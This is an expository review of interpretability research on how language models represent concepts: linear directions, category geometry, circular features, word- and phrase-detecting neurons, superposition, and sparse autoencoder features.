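Steering gave the right results on average. Moving from plant towards animal raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 and changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds between a particular reptile and a particular mammal often changed by a factor of two or three. Real category vectors only approximate the exact ones in the proof.

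### What right angles show

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, though both papers present right angles as evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector of length 1 has coordinates of about 1/64, so the inner product of two such vectors adds up 4,096 products of about 1/4,096 each. If the products have random signs, most of them cancel, and the sum, which is the cosine, is typically about 64 times the size of one product, or 1/64 (0.016). About 95% of random pairs therefore have cosines within 0.03 of zero. For Gemma 2B, the typical value is 1/45. Only cosines clearly larger than those expected for unrelated directions need an explanation.

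Whitening makes the problem worse, as Golechha and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024). If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could put all the word vectors at right angles to each other, and the result about subcategories would then hold for any classification. Suppose we have six words and arbitrarily call three of them "bleggs" and one of those three a "lant". The vector for blegg is the average of its three words, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), and the vector for lant is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The inner product of blegg with lant is 1/3, and so is the inner product of blegg with itself. Blegg is therefore at right angles to lant minus blegg, even though both categories are meaningless.

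Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so this holds only approximately. Golechha and colleagues tested how closely it holds by running the original code on categories made of random objects, and also on output embeddings that had never been trained. The right angles and polytopes appeared in both cases. They also found joy and sadness at right angles to each other, and argue that opposites should point in opposite directions. That example is less convincing, because opposites occur in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings.

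Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and included controls. When they paired each subcategory with a random parent, the cosine between the parent and the difference (child minus parent) was far from zero. As Lee and colleagues note, this result is trivial. Subtracting an unrelated parent vector from the child vector produces a vector that points partly away from the parent, with a cosine of −0.71 if the parent and child vectors have equal length.

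In another control, they shuffled the embeddings and the right angles remained, as we would expect from the blegg example. They then estimated each category from a random 70% of its words, drawn separately for each category, so that the words used for "mammal" were no longer a subset of those used for "animal". The real embeddings still gave cosines near zero, while the shuffled ones gave about −0.2.

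This last control shows something about meaning, but perhaps not about hierarchy. If a category's vector is the average of unrelated word vectors, and a subcategory has half as many words as its parent, sampling 70% of each gives an expected cosine of −0.24, because the two samples have different averages. Real animal words share a component, so different samples of them have similar averages, which would explain why the cosine stays near zero. The test with held-out words had already shown that categories have such a component. Once categories have a shared component, chance alone would put the extra component for mammals roughly at right angles to the shared one.

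The same caution applies to the results for Llama 2. Park and colleagues found that most separable concepts were nearly at right angles, while the verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language concepts. Such overlap can come from a shared word. The differences from "add" to "adding" and from "add" to "adds" both subtract the vector for "add", so their cosine would be about 0.5 even if the word vectors were random.

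Comparing inner products is somewhat more informative. In Llama 2, most separable concepts were also nearly at right angles under the ordinary inner product, but the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many others, and the causal inner product reduced these overlaps. In Gemma 2B, only the causal inner product gave a sensible pattern. The causal inner product whitens the vectors, which evidently removes something many of them have in common. But whitening would do this whether or not the concepts were causally separable.

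### Hierarchies from word counts

If right angles are weak evidence, the similarities between related categories still need an explanation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive them from how often words occur together. They measured co-occurrence with Karkada and colleagues' table M*, which is close to PMI for most pairs. On average, words that are closer in the WordNet hierarchy have higher values in the table. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve is

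M* ≈ 1.967 · e^(−1.235 · distance)

where the distance is the number of steps between two words in the tree. "Bird" and "animal" are one step apart, "bird" and "fish" two, and "bird" and "flower" four.

In a regular tree, this rule alone determines the main directions of the embeddings. In one such tree, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". A table of the curve's values for these seven words has a largest eigenvalue of about 3.47. Its direction gives all seven words the same sign, so it doesn't separate the branches. The next eigenvalue, 2.71, belongs to a direction that separates plants from animals. Two directions with eigenvalues of 1.80 then separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that broad divisions come before narrower ones whenever the values in the table are positive and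 decrease with distance.

Their word2vec-style vectors, built from M*, showed this order in many small trees sampled from WordNet, and so did Gemma 2B's output embeddings. Their account doesn't require the model to keep "animal" constant while it switches between "bird" and "fish", which was the reasoning behind Park and colleagues' definition. The pattern could be a by-product of word statistics, so finding it is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. The model may still use the pattern, since a direction that comes from word statistics can affect predictions.

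### Circles and spirals

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear hypothesis, in which models represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. One counterexample would refute the strong version, but the weak version is much harder to refute, because failing to find a direction for one concept doesn't show that other concepts lack one.

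The best-known counterexamples are days of the week and months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They found that both models arrange days and months in circles. They also report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions about adding days or months, such as which day comes two days after Saturday.

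If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, "the next day" has no single contrast direction. Each step from one day to the next turns by 51 degrees relative to the step before. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday therefore point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90. No fixed vector can move every day forward by one, although a rotation can.

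Individual days could still have presence directions. The inner product with Monday's own vector is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. The same arrangement therefore counts as linear for the concept "Monday" but not for "one day later".

Researchers still debate whether the models have a continuous circle for the days of the week. A model might instead have a separate direction for each day, with seven endpoints that happen to lie on a ring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines this in Llama 3.1 8B with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," varying the two days and how likely each one is. On a continuous circle, uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday could look the same as certainty about Tuesday. With separate directions, the hidden state could be a mixture of Monday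 and Wednesday without being closer to Tuesday than to either of them.

A model can represent numbers along a spiral, which combines a straight direction with a circle. If each full turn covered ten numbers, 17 and 27 would be at the same angle but at different heights, so the model could represent both a number's size and its last digit. Lee and colleagues list two studies that found spirals. Kantamneni and Tegmark found them for two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and the other study found one for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

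Circles and maps in embeddings may not require a special mechanism. According to Nava and Wyart, earlier work derived them from co-occurrence in the same way as contrast directions. Continuous attributes, such as the season of a month or the latitude of a city, produce smooth curves and surfaces.

One reply to these counterexamples is that a concept may occupy a small subspace instead of a single direction. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, which is still a linear subspace that a researcher can read from or intervene on. Engels and colleagues take this view and extend the idea of superposition to features with several dimensions. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. Any seven points fit into six dimensions after shifting the origin, so the days of the week would pass a test for six dimensions automatically, but they could fail a test for a plane. Anyone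 who defends the hypothesis this way should therefore state the number of dimensions in advance.

### Relations that depend on training data

For some relations, a linear representation appears only if the model has seen enough examples. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo and colleagues studied factual relations, such as country to capital, by testing how well a linear mapping could take the representation of "France" to "Paris", and likewise for other pairs. This test is looser than requiring a contrast direction, because a linear mapping can rotate and stretch vectors as well as shift them.

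The quality of the mapping was closely related to how often the two words in each pair occurred together in the training data. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the results for GPT-J and OLMo 7B, frequent relations such as country and capital had a linear representation, while rarer ones such as company and chief executive did not. Word2vec shows a similar difference between capitals and currencies. Merullo and colleagues found the link with frequency at every stage of training, so the model's overall capability doesn't fully explain it.

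Frequency may not be the direct cause. The quality of the mapping was also highly correlated with the model's accuracy on questions about the relation when given a few examples, and a model can hardly have a good mapping for facts it doesn't know. Retraining the model on data with different frequencies would be a better test. Until then, failing to find a direction for a rare relation doesn't show that the relation is unsuited to one.

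### Last-layer theory and middle-layer experiments

Park and colleagues' proofs, like those of Jiang and colleagues, cover only the final hidden state and the output embeddings. There is also no reason why the covariance of the output embeddings should define angles in earlier layers. Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question.

However, experiments often find the clearest directions in the middle of the network. In the studies that Lee and colleagues survey, probing and steering for sentiment and toxic language work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. For time and place, performance stops improving about halfway through.

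A likely explanation is that the model uses the last layer's hidden state only to predict the next token. After "The film was wonderful. I saw it on", the next word may well be a day of the week, and the reviewer's opinion hardly affects which one. Attention can carry the sentiment to later positions from the middle layers but not from the last layer's hidden state, so keeping the sentiment there would do little to improve the model's predictions.

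If this is right, the theory and the experiments often concern different kinds of concept as well as different layers. Park and colleagues define a concept as a property of the next word, such as whether it will be "king" or "queen". A sentiment probe usually tests for a property of the text so far. The proofs therefore don't explain why sentiment has a direction in the middle layers, and finding one there doesn't confirm them.

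The difference matters most for concepts that take more than one token to write, such as "black hole", because they have no row of their own in the output table. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out the same problem with representing the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, so it looks for hierarchies in the hidden states of the intermediate layers, where a model can combine the tokens of a name.

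## Recordings of single neurons that respond to words and phrases

A model that represents "black hole" as a unit must detect its two tokens together in some layer. Feed-forward blocks are a natural place to look for this. Their neurons are also the most plausible place for a single number to represent a word, because the nonlinear activation function acts on each neuron separately. To check whether neurons respond to particular words or phrases, researchers run a model on millions of tokens of text and record when each neuron is active.

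### What the two hypotheses predict

One hypothesis is that each word has its own neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a neuron the "blue" neuron if its value is large whenever the word "blue" occurs and near zero otherwise, and if changing that value shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. Neuroscientists call this idea the grandmother cell, after an imagined brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The other hypothesis is that each word corresponds to a pattern over many neurons, and each of those neurons is also part of the patterns for many other words.

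| Test | One neuron per word | A pattern over many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity: does the neuron fire only for this word? | Yes | No, it also fires for unrelated words |
| Coverage: does it fire whenever the word occurs? | Yes | Possibly, but so do other neurons |
| Ablation: what does the model lose without it? | This word and little else | A little of many words |

There is plenty of room between the two. A word could have five neurons, some of them shared with other words.

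### Neurons that detect single tokens

The best evidence for dedicated neurons comes from OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on more than five million tokens of encyclopedia text, forum posts, code and other material. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's value is either exactly zero or positive, and nobody has to choose a threshold for "active". A neuron counted as a token detector if it passed three steps:

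1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
2. Of the tokens that trigger it, keep those for which it is active at least 95% of the time they occur.
3. The tokens that remain must still account for at least 95% of its activations.

The second step tests coverage and the third tests selectivity. In the first half of the 66-billion-parameter model, 5,351 neurons passed. No layer detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the neurons detect over 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it don't.

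Larger models have more token detectors. In smaller models, the number rises over the first layers and then falls, while models with at least 13 billion parameters have many from the first layer. The early layers also contain neurons that did not fire on any of 20 million tokens. These make up more than 70% of some layers in the 66-billion-parameter model, but the second half of the network has hardly any. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with simple patterns such as individual words, which are few enough for some to have their own neuron, while later layers deal with far more concepts than they have neurons.

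Even so, token detectors are rare. The 66-billion-parameter model has about 2.4 million neurons, so 5,351 is roughly 0.2% of them.

It is also doubtful that these neurons detect concepts. Most respond to several forms of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather" with and without a leading space, so they do group tokens that have separate rows in the embedding table. But they fire regardless of the preceding text, so a neuron like this for "Apple" could not distinguish the company from the fruit. One detector for "school" also responds to "chool", a fragment that means nothing by itself.

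When one of these neurons is active, the feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by the neuron's value. Voita and colleagues compared these vectors with the output embeddings. The vector for the "weather" neuron lowers the score of "weather" and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow it. For over 80% of token detectors, the added vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. This makes the hidden state less like the current token, as part of turning it into a prediction of the next one.

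This last finding may not carry over to newer models. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined twelve models with gated neurons, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A gated neuron takes two inner products with the hidden state, applies the curved function to one and multiplies the result by the other. Its value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its vector in one context and subtract it in another. In the early and middle layers of all twelve models, the typical neuron adds a vector somewhat similar to the one it detects. Neurons that remove the vector they detect become common only in the last few layers. The comparison with OPT is indirect, because Gerstner and Schütze looked at the weights of all neurons, and a small group of token detectors could behave differently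 from the rest.

### Neurons that respond to two-word phrases

Phrases far outnumber tokens, so a separate neuron for each phrase is much less plausible. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons, to distinguish each phrase from text containing only one of its two words. With k = 1, the probe uses the single neuron that best makes this distinction.

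For every phrase, they found many neurons that did this almost perfectly. But when they ran the same neurons on a much wider range of text, each one also fired for many unrelated phrases. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". On ten billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who checked only the strongest examples would mistake it for a detector of these German words. The second hypothesis predicts this combination of good coverage and poor selectivity.

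The two studies are consistent with each other. OPT's larger models also have more neurons dedicated to particular pairs and triples of tokens. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model is about ten times the size of the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues used.

### How several neurons isolate one phrase

If "social security" shares all its neurons with other phrases, the model needs some way to tell them apart. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of a Pythia model that each respond to the phrase, and whose sum separates it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. These invented values show how that can work:

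| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| "social" followed by another word | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated phrase 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Unrelated phrase 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Unrelated phrase 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

No threshold on a single neuron detects "social security", since each of the three neurons responds more strongly to an unrelated phrase, but a threshold of 7 on the sum of their values does. The sum is the inner product of the three values with (1, 1, 1), so "social security" has a presence direction in the space of these neurons, even though none of them is dedicated to it.

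The method depends on how much the phrases overlap. Suppose n neurons each have the value a for the target phrase and at most b for anything else, and no other input activates more than m of them. Then the sum is certain to isolate the phrase if

n · a > m · b

In the table, 9 is greater than 5, but if a phrase activated two of the neurons at 5 each, its sum would be 10 and the test would fail.

Neurons can represent a very large number of phrases even if any two phrases share few neurons. If each phrase uses three neurons and no two phrases share more than one, nine neurons are enough for 12 phrases, and 1,000 neurons are enough for about 166,000, with each neuron responding to about 500 of them. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this scheme suits two-word phrases particularly well, because only one pair of tokens can end at any position. "Social security" and "prime factors" can therefore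 never be active at the same position and add to each other's sums.

Gurnee and colleagues compared probes on single neurons with probes on random combinations of neurons, and the single neurons predicted phrases better. If phrases were spread evenly over all the neurons in a layer, the two would have done equally well. For most phrases, between one and five neurons stood out, and many others were weaker predictors. The code therefore lies between the two hypotheses, though closer to the second.

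### Why more concepts than dimensions can fit

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in very small networks. A network of this kind compresses a list of concept values f into a shorter vector x and then tries to recover the list:

x = W f, then f′ = ReLU(Wᵀ x + b)

One experiment used five concepts of differing importance and a two-dimensional x. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

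In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If only concept 1 is active, with a value of 1, the inner products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four are interference. ReLU removes the negative ones, and a bias of −0.31 removes the other two. This leaves 0.69 for concept 1, which larger weights can scale back up to 1.

That correction is exact only for concepts that are either fully on or fully off. A concept with a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this shrinkage as a tradeoff for suppressing interference.

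The problem is worse when two concepts are active together. If concepts 1 and 3 are active, each has an inner product of only 0.19, while concept 2, which lies between them, has 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, only concept 2 has a nonzero output, although it was inactive.

Such collisions are rare when the concepts are rarely active. If each is active with probability p, independently of the others, a given pair is active together with probability p². When p falls from 10% to 1%, the benefit of representing a concept falls by a factor of ten, but the harm from collisions falls by a factor of a hundred. Most words and phrases appear at very few positions in a text, which makes them good candidates for superposition.

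Real models also have far more than two dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so one active concept hardly interferes with another. The interference from a hundred concepts active at once would typically add up to about 0.16, so it depends much more on how many concepts are active together than on how many are stored.

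Superposition explains how a model stores concepts better than it explains how neurons recognise them. Neurons have to recognise a phrase such as "social security", while a hidden state only has to hold it once an earlier layer has done so. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their networks to real ones. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, since a model with few concepts could also have them if it stored those concepts in directions that don't line up with its neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also infer superposition because individual neurons outperform random combinations of neurons, and because a model must recognise more phrases and names than it has neurons, though this second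 point is a plausible estimate rather than a count.

### What a selective neuron or a good probe leaves open

Some neurons in the Pythia models, mostly in the middle layers, seem dedicated to a kind of text rather than to particular words. One fires on French and another on code in the programming language Go. When Gurnee and colleagues set the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model to zero, the model's loss on French rose by 8% on average and hardly changed on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the same experiment raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and presumably others also detect French. A neuron can therefore be highly selective even if removing it barely affects the model's performance.

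A neuron's selectivity is hard to establish because it depends on everything the neuron doesn't respond to. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and it could have other triggers too rare to appear in the sample.

The concept a neuron represents may also depend on how active the neuron is. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Haider and colleagues in which concepts that shared a neuron activated it in ranges that overlapped little. If this held generally, a single neuron could distinguish several concepts without other neurons. But Haider and colleagues used text classification datasets, which have far fewer categories than a language has phrases.

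*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) extended the compound-word test to 1,500 phrases in newer models and found a different weakness of probes. The best neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the probability that a neuron has a higher value on a random occurrence of the phrase than on a random other example. But in ordinary text, the place where each of these neurons was most active was its target phrase in close to 0% of cases.

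The two results are compatible because phrases are rare. An AUC of 0.988 means that, on average, about 1.2% of the other examples activate the neuron more than an occurrence of the phrase does. If ordinary text were similar, a million tokens containing the phrase ten times would have about 12,000 other places where the neuron was more active than at a typical occurrence of the phrase. The probe shows that the neuron carries information about the phrase, but the neuron is a poor detector of it.

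A probe that needs several neurons is also ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. A model could have one perfectly selective neuron for each of "living", "female" and "soccer". A probe for the combination would then fail with one neuron and succeed with three, just as it would if the concept were in superposition.

### Newer models

Shabalin and Piotrowski's phrase test mostly confirms the findings from Pythia, except in Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose best neurons were most active on the target phrase in 20.1% of cases. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many separate feed-forward networks per layer and uses only a few for each token. It has many more neurons than an ordinary model that uses the same computation per token, so the result fits the trend in OPT that more neurons allow more dedicated ones.

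They also argue that neurons are easier to interpret than is often thought, at least late in the network. They compared neurons with the units of transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block using more units, few of which are active at a time. In late layers, over half of the active transcoder units closely matched a single neuron, but in the early layers of two of the models almost none did. The early layers are where Gurnee and colleagues found the compound-word neurons and saw the strongest signs of superposition. A neuron's strong activations were also about as coherent as those of a transcoder unit, while its weaker ones were more mixed. Consistent with this, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, predicted neurons' activity better when they sorted each neuron's activations into separate meanings than when they wrote one explanation for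 all of them.

Grammar seems to involve a small number of neurons, but well more than one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "is" and "are" after subjects such as "the parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice. Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons and fixing all the others at their average values preserved the model's preference almost completely, while fixing only those 200 nearly eliminated it. They needed about a hundred times as many units when they used the coordinates of the feed-forward blocks' outputs instead, which is more evidence that individual neurons are better units for analyzing the model than those coordinates.

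Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for one neuron per concept by studying names. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they looked for "entity cells" for 200 well-known people, places and other entities. They gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", recorded every neuron at the last token of the name, and chose the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

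To test whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers multiplied a neuron's value by a negative number. Multiplying one neuron's value by −3 lowered the score for facts about Barack Obama from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had an effect specific to their entity. The researchers also replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector for an entity, and switched on one entity's neurons. For questions the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was then among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used the wrong entity's neuron. For most of the entities where this worked, one neuron was enough.

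Both interventions are stronger than ordinary ablation or activation. Multiplying by −3 pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction, so it doesn't show that the model would lose access to facts about Obama if the neuron were merely inactive. To switch neurons on, Yona and colleagues tried up to 200 times the usual change and kept the multiple that worked best for each entity. They compared the neurons' activity with their activity on 399 generic prompts, too few to reveal rare unrelated triggers like those in Pythia. The effects were also much less consistent in Llama, Mistral and OLMo models. One neuron can give Qwen2.5 access to facts about a person, but there may be other ways to reach those facts, and they can be spread over many other neurons.

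Unlike the token detectors in OPT, some entity cells respond to names that share few or no tokens. The Obama neuron still ranked first for most misspellings of his name, the FBI neuron for different forms of the acronym, and the Paris neuron for the city's name in several languages. Written form may still affect which neuron responds. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" have the same neuron, as do "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where Yona and colleagues took their recordings. But "Mexico" and "New Mexico" also end in the same word, and their neurons are in different layers.

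## Word and concept features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on a model's hidden states. It learns a large set of directions such that each hidden state is roughly a sum of a few of them. This training needs no labels, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for "social security" by labelling texts that contain the phrase and training a probe on them. Researchers find out what a direction stands for by looking at the texts in which it is active.

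### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on hidden states from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder computes one number per feature from the hidden state x:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a learned direction and b_i a learned bias. If the bias is negative, weak matches come out as zero. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up another set of learned directions d_i, each multiplied by its feature's value:

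x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The penalty includes the length of d_i because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by making every f_i tiny and every d_i very long.

In the pentagon of five concepts from Elhage and colleagues' toy network, the penalty favours using one feature per active concept, even though the five directions overlap. When only concept 1 is active, the autoencoder could rebuild the vector from feature 1 with a value of 1. It could also use the two neighbouring features with a value of 1.62 each, since their sum points in the same direction as feature 1. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second.

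A feature is a single unit in the autoencoder, with one value at each position in the text. In the model it is a direction, or strictly speaking two, as Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* The encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the hidden state. Both directions normally involve all the coordinates of the hidden state, so an autoencoder unit for "Manhattan" is not evidence that the model has a neuron for "Manhattan".

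Templeton and colleagues found that most features are not copies of neurons. They correlated a random sample of features with every neuron in the preceding layers, and for 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The features didn't match single coordinates of the hidden state either. Shabalin and Piotrowski found much closer matches in late layers, but they were imitating one feed-forward block at a time, whereas a hidden state is the sum of everything the earlier layers have added.

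The three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these features together explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

### Features for single words

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features that respond to one word. They examined 3.9 million features from public autoencoders for six models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each feature they took the 20 tokens that activate it most and applied three criteria:

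- The second-strongest activation is at most 70% of the strongest.
- At least 60% of the 20 tokens are forms of the same word.
- The top token starts with a space, which excludes most word fragments.

The name "single-token feature" is a little misleading because the second criterion groups capitalised and inflected forms of a word. One feature in GPT-2 Small responds to "follow", "Follow", "follows", "followed" and "following", and another responds to "Egypt" and "Egyptian". The "weather" neuron in OPT groups tokens in the same way.

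Cho and colleagues report shares of 1.48% for GPT-2 Small, 0.47% for Gemma-2-9B's smaller counterpart, Gemma-2-2B, and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B. The GPT-2 Small figure is the 364 features found across all twelve layers divided by the 24,576 features in one layer. As a share of the features in all twelve layers, it is only 0.12%. Of the 364 features, 331 are in the first layer, where attention has not yet brought in information from other words.

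The decoder directions of these features have an average cosine of 0.67 with the input embedding of their token, compared with 0.39 for other features. In GPT-2, two arbitrary whole-word tokens have an average cosine of 0.27, so the 0.39 may reflect little more than what all tokens share. The 0.67 is a clear match, but it corresponds to an angle of 48 degrees, so the autoencoder has found a direction related to the word's embedding rather than the embedding itself.

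Features tied to words are much more common under a looser criterion. Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder direction by the output embeddings to see which tokens it promotes. They counted a feature if its top tokens stood out from the rest and were similar in both spelling and embedding. About 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed. Liu and Deng set the thresholds at the median of one layer, so these percentages are more useful for comparing layers than as absolute shares.

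Some features from layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B reflect spelling, and others reflect meaning. One promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", which share only letters. Another promotes "your" and its Thai and Lithuanian equivalents. A third has both "trust" and "distrust" among its top tokens, so even a feature with a clear topic may not distinguish opposites.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate input and output embedding tables, many encoder directions in the early layers match input embeddings, but almost none do after the first third of the network. The share of features whose decoder directions match output embeddings starts near zero and rises to over 50% in the last layer. Early features mostly respond to the current word, while late ones mostly make a possible next word more likely.

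### Removing a single-word feature

To test whether the model depends on these features, Cho and colleagues subtracted f_i d_i from the hidden state wherever a feature was active and measured the change in its token's score. Across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, the score fell significantly more than when they removed other features of similar strength in 178 of 208 layers.

For this test they instead selected features by how well the decoder direction matches one token's input embedding. Subtracting a vector that resembles a token's embedding might lower that token's score whatever the feature does, so they also compared single-token features with the best-matching other features they could find. The single-token features still had a larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested, but in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B the other features also lowered the score substantially, by 1.32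 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features.

Most of the effects are small. The median change in Gemma-2-2B with the GemmaScope autoencoders is −0.0024, which lowers the odds of the token by about 0.2%. If a feature is active on "Manhattan", the measurement uses the score for "Manhattan" as the next word, which is an unusual prediction because the word would have to repeat immediately. A lower score doesn't show that the model has lost information about the text's topic. Liu and Deng found larger effects, with medians of 0.8 to 7.1 per layer, when they removed features on the prompts that activate them most strongly and measured the score of the token each feature promotes most.

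Both the number of such features and their effects change with the autoencoder:

- *How many there are.* By the criteria based on activations, they are 46 times as common in Gemma-2-9B with GemmaScope as in Llama 3.1 8B with LlamaScope. By the match with embeddings, the shares are 0.55% and 0.27%. On a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders of equal size but different designs gave between 0.38% and 0.99%.
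- *How much the model depends on them.* After the removal of a feature, its token's rank at the same layer stayed within twice its former value for 96–98% of LlamaScope features, but for only 62–71% of GemmaScope features in the two Gemma-2 models.

Cho and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that other LlamaScope features compensate. But the two families of autoencoders were trained on different families of models, so the comparison can't separate the autoencoder's effect from the model's. Cho and colleagues also compute the ranks with the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers.

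The comparisons within one model are more convincing. In layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, removing a single-token feature lowered the score by an average of 0.152 in an autoencoder that allows 25 active features per token, and by 0.036 in one that allows 100. Presumably each feature has to account for more of the hidden state when fewer can be active. For the token "al" (as in "et al.") at layer 22, the drop was 0.38 in one family of autoencoders and 2.72 in another trained on the same model. The two families agreed on how many later layers the removal disturbs for 93% of code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29% of function words.

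### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature of Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder responds to the multi-word name "Golden Gate Bridge" in different writing systems. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, leaving out any English in brackets. This feature had the highest average activation in every case. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although they trained the autoencoder only on text. Most of these inputs have few or no tokens in common, so the direction can't depend on one way of writing the name.

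Nearly all of the feature's strongest activations are on references to the bridge. Weaker activations also occur on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature's name therefore gives a false sense of security, because the text usually isn't about the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that strong activations matter most for the model's behaviour. They also admit that they had no rigorous way to measure how often a feature stays inactive when its concept is present. A high value is therefore good evidence that the text is about the bridge, but a low value leaves it unclear whether it is.

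When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature's value at ten times the highest they had seen in text, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the direction affects the model's output in a way that fits its interpretation, even in contexts where the feature is normally inactive. But no ordinary text produces such a value, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature does at its usual strength.

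Another of their features activates on a given spelling in some contexts but not in others. It activates on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, where the typo causes an error, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence about directions. It also activates on a division by zero, which is another kind of program error.

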